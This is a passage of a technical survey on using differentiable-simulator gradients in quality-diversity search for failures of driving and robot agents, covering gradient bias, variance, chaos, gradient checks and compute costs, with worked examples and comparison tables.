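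CaDRE is the baseline such a method would have to beat. On three kinds of traffic scene, it filled 54% to 57% of its archive's 4,000 cells, while CMA-ES searching only for crashes filled 16% to 23%. Its simulator already uses a differentiable car model, so an experiment could keep the same scenes, measures and number of runs and change only the source of the branches. The experiment would be most informative if the search controlled several cars. CaDRE perturbs one car at a time, and extending its search to KING's four cars would mean learning a covariance matrix with about 205,000 distinct entries.

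## When the gradients mislead

A simulator can return a correct derivative that doesn't help the search, because the derivative describes the effect of an infinitely small change and each branch takes a finite step. Over that step the score may stay flat or jump, and in a long test a tiny change can grow into a large one.

### Crash or no crash

Suppose a tester scores the braking car 1 if it hits the obstacle and 0 if it doesn't. In the starting scenario, with a speed of 20 m/s, a one-second delay and a 50-metre gap, the car stops 5 metres short and scores 0. It still scores 0 if it goes slightly faster, brakes slightly later or starts slightly closer, so the slopes of the score with respect to speed, delay and gap are all zero. They are also zero inside the crash region, where every nearby scenario scores 1. The score changes only at the boundary where the car just touches the obstacle.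 It jumps there, so it has no slope, and a search almost never lands exactly on that boundary anyway.

CMA-MEGA still has the headway gradient, and shortening the headway eventually causes a crash. But the delay has no effect on headway, so no branch changes the delay, and every crash the search finds has a one-second delay. Small steps along the headway gradient also keep v² + g² constant. From 20 m/s and 50 metres, that path reaches its first crash at about 21.3 m/s and a headway of 2.33 seconds. At a headway of 2.5 seconds, the path contains only the original near miss, even though a car at 25 m/s would crash at that headway. A tester reading the archive could wrongly conclude that a 2.5-second headway is safe.

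Scoring the overshoot in metres solves this problem. The force of the impact wouldn't work as a score because it is zero in every near miss. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) describes the same problem in robotics, where the contact gradient gives a robot's hand no direction towards an object it isn't touching.

A smooth score can still jump when the agent changes its decision. Suppose the driving system changes lanes instead of braking whenever the gap is under 46 metres. At 20 m/s with a one-second delay, the car needs 45 metres to stop. Between 50 and 46 metres, each metre taken off the gap makes the car stop a metre closer to the obstacle, as the gradient correctly indicates. But following the gradient further doesn't lead to a crash, because below 46 metres the car changes lanes and misses the obstacle.

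### Bias that the samples don't reveal

Averaging over small random variations can smooth out a jump. The car crashes whenever its speed exceeds 21.4 m/s. If its speed varies around 20 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, it crashes about 8% of the time. This probability rises smoothly with the average speed, by 0.15 per m/s at 20 m/s.

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) analysed two ways to estimate such a slope. The *first-order* estimate differentiates each random run and averages the gradients. The *zeroth-order* estimate uses no derivatives. It subtracts the undisturbed run's score from each run's score, multiplies the difference by that run's random disturbance, averages the products and divides by the variance of the disturbance.

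The table shows both applied to the car, with 100 runs per estimate. The middle rows use a straight ramp instead of the jump from 0 to 1, as a simulator might to make the score differentiable. The ± figures are typical errors.

| Score | True slope | First-order | Zeroth-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot in metres | 3.5 | ±0.01 | ±0.5 |
| Crash, ramp 1 m/s wide | 0.16 | ±0.04 | ±0.05 |
| Crash, ramp 0.01 m/s wide | 0.15 | 0 in 86% of batches, otherwise 1 or more | ±0.05 |
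| Crash, sudden jump | 0.15 | always 0 | ±0.05 |

On the smooth score, gradients are about 40 times as precise. With the sudden jump, the first-order estimate is *biased*, meaning that it is wrong on average no matter how many runs go into it. All 100 gradients are zero, so a tester who judged the estimate by its spread would see none and trust it completely.

The problem with the narrow ramp is less obvious, because its first-order estimate is correct on average. Only about one run in 660 lands on the ramp, where the slope is 100, so most batches miss it and give an estimate of zero with no spread. A batch with one hit gives an estimate of 1, nearly seven times the true value. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*. Because of it, making a jump continuous doesn't necessarily make its gradient useful.

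They also found that the better estimate can depend on a single simulator setting. In one task, a block had to push another block to a target over 200 time steps, and the simulator modelled the contact between them as a spring. First-order gradients found better pushes when the spring constant was 10, but zeroth-order estimates did when it was 1,000, because the stiff spring made the first-order gradients vary so much. In a tennis-like task with 21 parameters, the paddle trained on first-order gradients still missed many balls, while zeroth-order training succeeded.

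Softer contact gives better gradients but less realistic physics. According to *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, gradient errors grow with contact stiffness, impact speed and time step length, and steps short enough to fix them make the simulation too slow. *Ostrich* (2026) describes the same trade-off in current GPU simulators.

### Long tests and chaos

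A gradient through a simulated run multiplies the effects of all its time steps. If each step enlarges an earlier change by 5%, the change is 50 times as large after 80 steps and 17,000 times as large after 200. If each step shrinks it by 5%, less than 2% remains after 80 steps. In a chaotic system, small changes grow this way until the outcomes are unrelated.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, measured the effect on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The robot's score changed smoothly with the controller's parameters over a few time steps, but became jagged over more. Averaging over random runs made the score smooth again, but the variance of the gradients still grew exponentially with the length of the run. Averaging more gradients reduces the error slowly, since halving it takes four times as many.

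Repeated contact seems to cause much of the problem. Shu and colleagues simulated a chain of masses and springs thrown at a wall, varying the launch speed slightly between runs. The spread of the gradients stayed about the same however long the run lasted when the chain bounced once and flew away, but it grew about 70-fold between 40 and 1,300 steps when the chain bounced between two walls. A driving test that ends at the first collision may therefore be less affected than a test of a walking robot, whose feet hit the ground throughout.

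Rounding errors can also change a gradient's direction. In another experiment with the chain, Shu and colleagues computed the same gradient in single and double precision. After 80 steps the two gradients pointed 38° apart, and after 320 steps about 61°, though the loss differed by only about two parts in 10,000. The gradient's length was not unusual, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem.

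An inaccurate direction is sometimes harmless. Shu and colleagues also compared an exact gradient with one that treated the simulator's unfinished calculations as if they had converged. They used each gradient to adjust the stiffness of the springs so that the chain would end in a target position. In one setting the two gradients were typically 59° apart, but the results were too close to tell apart. When the target came from a more accurate simulation, the exact gradient removed more than 99% of the error and the approximate one only 11%. A tester therefore can't judge from the angle alone whether a gradient will work.

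### Is bias or variance the bigger problem?

Suh and colleagues proposed blending the two estimates and relying more on the zeroth-order one when they disagree too much. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, April 2026) repeated the earlier experiments and confirmed the bias in tasks with a ball hitting a wall, sliding friction and tennis. In the stiff pushing task, however, the problem was variance. The paper also found that the blending method needed a different threshold for each task, ranging from 0.005 to 100 million.

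They replaced the threshold with a test that compares the spread of the gradients with the spread of the scores. If a function is smooth and the scores vary a lot, the gradients must either be large on average or vary too. The test trusts the gradients only if, apart from an allowance for sampling error,

gradient variance ≥ 2(1 − c) × score variance / σ² − 2 × (average gradient)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the random disturbance and c is a tolerance, set to 0.3. For the car scored by crash or no crash, the gradient variance is 0 and the right-hand side is about 0.105, so the test rejects the gradients. For the overshoot in metres, the right-hand side is negative and the gradients pass. On the repeated optimisation tasks, any tolerance from 0.1 to 0.9 worked about equally well.

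Onoda and colleagues then trained controllers for a cart balancing a pole, for Ant, and for a one-legged robot called Hopper. They made the ground contact 10 times stiffer for Ant and 50 times stiffer for Hopper. On these tasks, the 2022 method, which detects bias, did no better even after tuning than giving more weight to whichever estimate varied less. Setting those weights separately for each time step and each action worked best on Ant and improved on the simple weighting for Hopper. Onoda and colleagues conclude that controlling variance often matters more in practice than detecting jumps.

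That conclusion may not hold for failure search. A walking robot earns reward over many steps, so a single jump may have little effect on the total. A crash score can depend entirely on one event, which makes it more like the ball and the wall. A tester should probably check for jumps first, and address variance once the score is smooth.

### Averaging only at contact

In *Bundled Contact Gradients* (September 2026), Aditya, Cheng and colleagues reduced the variance of the gradient without softening the contact. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to run, jump, fight and dance by imitating recorded motions. Whenever the contact force exceeds 400 newtons, their simulator makes ten copies of the robot, each with the touching foot shifted by about a centimetre and its velocity slightly changed. It simulates all ten for two control steps, then continues from their average state. The gradient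 passes through every copy, so one unusual contact has less influence on it.

Stiff contact was necessary for the controllers to transfer to another simulator. Those trained with the softest contact fell in all 20 runs there, and those trained with the stiffest fell in none. The same first-order training stalled at a low reward without the ten copies, but with them it reached rewards comparable to those of PPO, a standard method that doesn't differentiate the simulator, using less than a tenth as many simulated samples. In the other simulator, its average position error was 13.5 cm on the fighting motion, compared with 34.3 cm for PPO, and 34.1 cm on running, compared with 42.8 cm. The two were close on dancing and jumping, although the PPO controller kept both feet on the ground during the jump. The new controllers also performed the motions on a real robot.

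The method requires contact that is stiff but still continuous. Averaging zero gradients still gives zero, so it would not help with the crash-or-no-crash score or recover the effect of the sudden lane change. The averaged state of ten robots is also one that no single run reached, so a failure search could use the averaged simulation to compute gradients but should score its scenarios in the ordinary simulation.

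### What bad gradients do to an archive

These studies optimised controllers and motions, not archives of failures, so we have to infer their consequences for DQD from how its algorithms work. OMG-MEGA and CMA-MEGA normalise every gradient to unit length, so an exploding gradient can't move a scenario far across the parameter space, though its direction may still be wrong.

Normalising very small gradients can help or harm the search. Suppose a tester replaces the crash-or-no-crash score with a steep sigmoid that rises from 0 to 1 over a few tenths of a metre of overshoot. Five metres short of a crash, the sigmoid's slope is around 10⁻²¹, but its gradient points the same way as the plain overshoot score's, so normalising restores a useful step. But if rounding or a minor term in the score adds an error of 10⁻⁸ to the gradient, that error is trillions of times larger than the real signal,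 and the search takes a full-sized step in a meaningless direction. A tester who averages gradients over several disturbed runs can set the average to zero when it is shorter than its own standard error. This protects against noise but not against the hidden bias described above.

A single bad gradient does more damage in CMA-MEGA, where all the branches in a round share it, than in OMG-MEGA, where it spoils only the branch from one parent. CMA-ES can learn to give a meaningless gradient a small coefficient, but that takes several rounds, and by then the search point has moved to a place where the gradient may be good again.

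A wrong objective gradient tends to leave cells with milder failures than they could hold, while a wrong measure gradient leaves cells empty.

Misleading gradients cannot create a false failure if the search runs every branch in the true simulator, because a misleading branch only wastes a run. A search through a surrogate is protected only if its outer loop runs the selected scenarios in the simulator. With a true simulator, the errors can therefore only make the agent look safer than it is. In a chaotic test, a genuine failure may also disappear when the tester reruns it with slightly different numbers, so it is worth rerunning the elites with small disturbances.

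### Checking the gradients

The short test steps suggested earlier for surrogates are a simple form of *finite differences*, which are slopes measured from ordinary runs. A tester can also measure slopes along a few random directions. For a direction u of length one and a distance h, the measured slope is

[f(θ + hu) − f(θ − hu)] / 2h

and it should be close to the dot product of ∇f and u. Each direction takes two runs at the simulator's usual settings, however many parameters there are, and the same runs also check the measures.

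Comparing a gradient with the slope measured over a short distance h tests whether the derivative is correct, but testing whether it is useful requires an h about as long as the search's own steps. Suppose the tester changes only the car's speed. The overshoot score has a measured slope of 3.5 at both h = 0.1 m/s and h = 2 m/s, which matches its gradient. The crash-or-no-crash score has a measured slope of 0 at h = 0.1 m/s, which also matches its gradient, so the useless gradient passes the check. At h = 2 m/s, the faster car crashes and the slower one doesn't, so the measured slope is 0.25 and no longer matches the gradient.

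The search runs every branch anyway, so the tester can also check the gradients without extra runs by comparing the predicted changes in the objective and measures with the actual changes. For the braking car's branch with coefficients (0.5, −2), the gradients predict that the overshoot will rise by 17.4 metres and the headway will fall by 0.28 seconds. The overshoot actually rose by 18.6 metres and the headway fell by 0.26 seconds, so these gradients are accurate at that step length. If the predicted direction of change is right in only about half of the branches, the gradient is no better than a guess. The tester should record these comparisons separately for the objective and each measure, since the gradient may be reliable for one and not for another.

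When the predictions are poor, a tester can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time:

- **Shorten the steps.** If the predictions improve, the gradients are right but the search is going too far along them.
- **Use double precision.** A large change in the gradient's direction points to rounding errors.
- **Soften the contact, or average over disturbed copies.** An improvement suggests that stiff contact was causing the trouble.
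- **Shorten the horizon.** The tester can pass the gradient back through only the last part of the run, or start the test closer to the dangerous moment.

KING's driving tests last 80 steps. If the gradient passed through only the last 20, it would be zero for everything the other cars did in the first 60, and the search could no longer use gradients to set up a crash early. Starting the test later avoids those zeros but excludes failures that take longer to develop.

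If a change helps, the tester can apply it to the gradients alone. The tester can then check whether the modified gradients work by comparing their predictions with the branches' results in the original simulator, which is the test that matters.

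## What the gradients cost and when they repay it

Even accurate gradients are not worth computing if they take more time than the tests they save. Below, E is the compute time for one evaluation, meaning one simulated run of a scenario with its score and measures. We assume that each backward pass takes 3E. That is the top of the range that Baydin and colleagues call typical, and it is consistent with RADIUM's camera tests, which took 1 to 4.5 times as long with derivatives as without.

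### The price of one round

With 36 new scenarios per round and two measures, a derivative-free search takes 36E per round. CMA-MEGA also tests the search point and runs three backward passes there, so its round takes 37E + 9E = 46E. OMG-MEGA runs three backward passes for every branch, so each new scenario takes 10E and the round takes 360E. Fontaine and Nikolaidis left it out of their image task for this reason. SQUAD combines all its scores and measures into one number, and a single backward pass from that number gives a scenario its whole step, so each new scenario takes 4E.

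| Method | Cost of a round of 36 | Scenarios from a budget of 10,000E |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative-free | 36E | 10,000 |
| CMA-MEGA | 46E | about 8,000 |
| SQUAD | 144E | 2,500 |
| OMG-MEGA | 360E | 1,000 |

CMA-MEGA's gradients are worth computing if 8,000 of its scenarios make a better archive than 10,000 from a derivative-free search. This result doesn't depend much on the assumed 3E per pass, since at 6E the round would still take only 55E.

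On the sphere task with 1,000 parameters, gradients saved far more compute than they used. CMA-MEGA's 10,000 rounds took about 460,000E by this arithmetic, and it scored more than twice as much as the best derivative-free method after a million rounds, or 36 million E. OMG-MEGA was also worth its compute there, at 3.6 million E. On the arm with 1,000 joints, however, OMG-MEGA used ten times as much compute as CMA-ME and scored 12 points less. With 100 joints, CMA-MEGA's extra 28% of compute brought no improvement.

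### Finite differences

A tester without a differentiable simulator can estimate the gradients by nudging one parameter at a time and rerunning the test. Each run returns the objective and every measure, so n runs, plus the run at the search point, give all k+1 gradients. The n extra runs take nE, however many measures there are.

For the braking car, three extra runs are enough to estimate both gradients. Raising the speed from 20 to 21 m/s changes the overshoot from −5 to −1.44 metres and the headway from 2.5 to 2.38 seconds. Increasing the delay by 0.1 seconds adds 2 metres to the overshoot, and increasing the gap by 1 metre reduces the overshoot by 1 metre and adds 0.05 seconds of headway. The measured gradients are (3.56, 20, −1) for overshoot and (−0.119, 0, 0.05) for headway, close to the exact values of (3.5, 20, −1) and (−0.125, 0, 0.05). The three runs take 3E, whereas two backward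 passes would take 6E.

Under the same assumption, the two approaches take the same amount of computation when n = 3(k+1), which is nine parameters with two measures. The joystick task with the robot arm has nine parameters, so a differentiable simulator would save no computation there.

| Parameters | Finite differences | Three backward passes | Saving on the gradients | Saving on the whole round |
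|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9E | 9E | none | none |
| 25 | 25E | 9E | 64% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1,000E | 9E | 99% | 96% |

Cutting computation by a quarter would rarely justify rewriting a simulator for a search over 25 parameters, the number in Zhao and colleagues' robot scenarios, but it could make an otherwise impossible search over 1,000 parameters feasible.

The nudged scenarios used for finite differences are also real tests, so the search can add them to the archive. They are independent of one another, so a tester with enough machines can run them all at once, whereas a backward pass has to work through the time steps in order.

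The main weakness of finite-difference gradients is their sensitivity to noise. If repeated runs of the same scenario vary by about 0.1 metres, nudging the speed by 0.1 m/s gives a slope that is typically wrong by 1.4 metres per m/s. A larger nudge reduces this error but adds error from curvature. Measuring on both sides of the search point removes most of the curvature error but requires twice as many nudged runs.

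### Memory in long tests

A backward pass needs intermediate values from every time step, so memory use grows with the length of the test. For a few cars that follow a bicycle model, these values take very little memory. A test with a camera and a neural-network driver must also store the values inside the renderer and the network. If these take 50 megabytes per step, a test of 80 steps needs 4 gigabytes and one of 1,000 steps needs 50 gigabytes, more than many graphics cards hold.

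The usual remedy is *checkpointing*. The program saves only the simulator's state, say every 32 steps. When the backward pass reaches a 32-step segment, the program reruns it from the saved state to recover the values it didn't save. The 1,000-step test then needs about 1.6 gigabytes plus the saved states. The reruns add up to roughly one more forward run, which raises a backward pass from 3E to 4E. If each of the three passes reruns the test separately, the gradients take 12E, and finite differences become competitive up to 12 parameters.

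Memory also limits how many scenarios a graphics card can differentiate at once. On their image tasks, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis cut SQUAD's population from 1,024 to 256 and its batches from 64 to 8 because of limited computing resources.

### What the clock showed

Counting evaluations can badly underestimate the time a search takes. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis reported each method's running time in minutes, with roughly the same number of evaluations per task. The faces task is the one with Tom Cruise images and two measures, and Sep-CMA-MAE is the derivative-free method that learns one variance per parameter.

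| Method | Backward passes | Rastrigin, 4 measures | Circles | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep-CMA-MAE | none | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| CMA-MEGA | k+1 per round | 64 | 8 | 233 |
| SQUAD | one per scenario | under 1 | 190 | 732 |

The circle task has five measures, so by the arithmetic CMA-MEGA should take about 1.5 times as long as a derivative-free search in rounds of 36, and it took 1.6 times as long. On the face task, where the batches held 16 scenarios, the predicted ratio is again about 1.5, but CMA-MEGA took 29 times as long. Adding objective gradients to DNS, the derivative-free search without cells, raised its time on the face task from 15 minutes to 207.

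Parallel computing probably explains part of this gap. With 36 processors, a derivative-free round takes as long as one evaluation. CMA-MEGA has to test the search point and compute the gradients before it can run its branches. That takes as long as five evaluations if the three gradient passes run in parallel, and eleven if they run one after another. Running several search points at once can keep otherwise idle processors busy.

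The different running times also make the scores harder to compare. CMA-MEGA did far better than Sep-CMA-MAE on the faces, but Sep-CMA-MAE stopped after eight minutes, and the experiment doesn't show what it would have found in 233. On the circles, SQUAD passed the final scores of all its rivals within 200 of its 1,000 iterations, but that is still about 38 minutes, compared with eight for CMA-MEGA. KING's car-crash tests are more informative because each method had the same 180 seconds. KING still found more crashes than CMA-ES, using a partial gradient that takes little compute.

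When each test takes very little compute, the search's own bookkeeping can take most of the time. This is probably why CMA-MEGA needed an hour on Rastrigin, where gradients take almost no time to compute. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* shows how this changes when tests take longer. On the two-measure sphere task, MAP-Elites took 39 seconds, CMA-MAE took 121, and the paper's new method, which trains a network to set its thresholds, took 398. On a face-generation task, where testing takes most of the time, CMA-MAE and the new method both took about 80 minutes.

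When a robot simulation lasts minutes, bookkeeping takes negligible time and the total depends on the number of runs. A surrogate then saves more time than gradients do. DSAS gets its gradients from a network with very little extra computation, but using them raised or lowered its score by only a few per cent.

### The price of more measures

Each additional measure adds a backward pass to a round of CMA-MEGA, so a round with k measures takes 37E + 3(k+1)E of compute. That is 46E with two measures, 88E with 16 and about 2,400E with 784. SQUAD takes 144E for 36 scenarios regardless of the number of measures, so CMA-MEGA uses less compute per scenario up to about 35 measures.

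The measured times don't isolate this effect. Going from two measures to seven on the image tasks lengthened CMA-MEGA's run by 45% and SQUAD's by 80%, even though SQUAD's number of passes stayed the same. The two tasks must differ in other ways that affect running time.

The image task in *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* is the extreme case, with 196,608 measure gradients per round. In principle, a search could avoid most of those backward passes. Each branch uses only a weighted sum of the gradients, and one backward pass from the weighted sum of the objective and measures computes it directly. A round with 36 branches would then need 36 passes, but the search could no longer normalise each gradient separately. Alternatively, the search could use forward-mode differentiation, which computes the effect of one parameter on every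 measure in a single pass. The task has 512 parameters, so this would take 512 passes.

The number of coefficients is a harder problem. CMA-ES would have to learn 196,609 of them to steer 512 parameters, and its covariance matrix would have about 19 billion distinct entries, so it is simpler to search the parameters directly.

Derivative-free methods can also handle many measures. On sphere tasks with 100 parameters, the search with learned thresholds filled 89% of the archive with 10 measures and 87% with 50, while CMA-MAE filled 7% and 24%. However, coverage is weak evidence of performance when cells are this large, and the paper did not test DQD methods. In Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's experiments with 16 measures and 1,024 parameters, the methods that used measure gradients still clearly performed best.

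### When the gradients are only estimates

Many agent tests provide no derivatives and have too many parameters for finite differences. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* studied this case with four simulated walking robots. The objective mainly rewarded speed, and the measures were the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. Each controller was a neural network with more than 16,000 weights, so finite differences would have taken over 16,000 runs per round.

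The team instead used half of each round's 200 runs to test random perturbations of the search point, and estimated the gradients from the results much as the zeroth-order method does. They used the same 100 runs for the objective and every measure, so the number of runs needed does not grow with k.

The estimate takes little compute but is rough. Even for a linear function without noise, 100 random directions in 16,000 dimensions give a gradient about 85° from the true one. The estimate is still useful, because a step along it moves about ten times as far in the direction of the true gradient as an equally long step in a random direction.

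One version of CMA-MEGA estimated all its gradients this way. Another took the objective gradient from TD3, which trains a network to predict future reward and can then supply gradients without further runs. Both were compared with PGA-MAP-Elites, which combines MAP-Elites with objective gradients from TD3. Each method had five trials per robot, with a million runs per trial.

The version with TD3 matched PGA-MAP-Elites in final QD-score but was slower on two robots. On the one-legged Hopper, it needed 400,000 runs to reach a score that PGA-MAP-Elites reached in 100,000. The version that estimated everything from random disturbances did significantly worse than PGA-MAP-Elites on two robots, and on Hopper it also did worse than plain MAP-Elites.

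Poor gradients may explain these results, but so may the speed at which the archives filled. Every method nearly filled its archive, usually within the first quarter of the run. After that, measure gradients could add little, yet estimating them used a large part of the budget. A tester with a black-box simulator faces conditions closer to these than to those of the 2021 benchmarks.

### Which conditions favour which method

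One bad condition, such as a pass-or-fail score, can outweigh several good ones. In the table, "measured" means an experiment compared the methods, and "inferred" means the conclusion follows from calculating the compute required or from experiments on other problems.

| Condition | Range | Method it favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 10 or fewer | Derivative-free search, with finite differences if gradients are needed | Mixed effect of gradients measured with DSAS; cost inferred |
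| | About 100 | CMA-MAE if noise fills the archive easily, otherwise CMA-MAEGA | Measured on benchmarks |
| | 1,000 or more | CMA-MEGA or CMA-MAEGA, with Adam if the score is uneven | Measured with exact gradients; inferred for failure search |
| Measures | Up to about 8 | CMA-MAEGA or SQUAD | Measured on benchmarks |
| | About 16 | SQUAD | Measured on one benchmark |
| | Hundreds | Derivative-free search with learned thresholds | Inferred |
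| Price of a test | Milliseconds | MAP-Elites as a first attempt | Running times measured; choice inferred |
| | Minutes | A surrogate, with or without gradients | Measured on robot-arm tests |
| Smoothness | Smooth score and measures | Gradient-based search, given enough parameters | Measured on benchmarks |
| | Jumps or very stiff contact | Derivative-free search, or gradients of a softened score | Bias and variance measured on control tasks; inferred for archives |
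| Horizon | Tens of steps | Backward passes through the simulator | Measured with KING, which had no archive |
| | Hundreds of steps with repeated contact | Derivative-free search, or gradients through a short part of the run | Growth of errors measured; inferred for archives |
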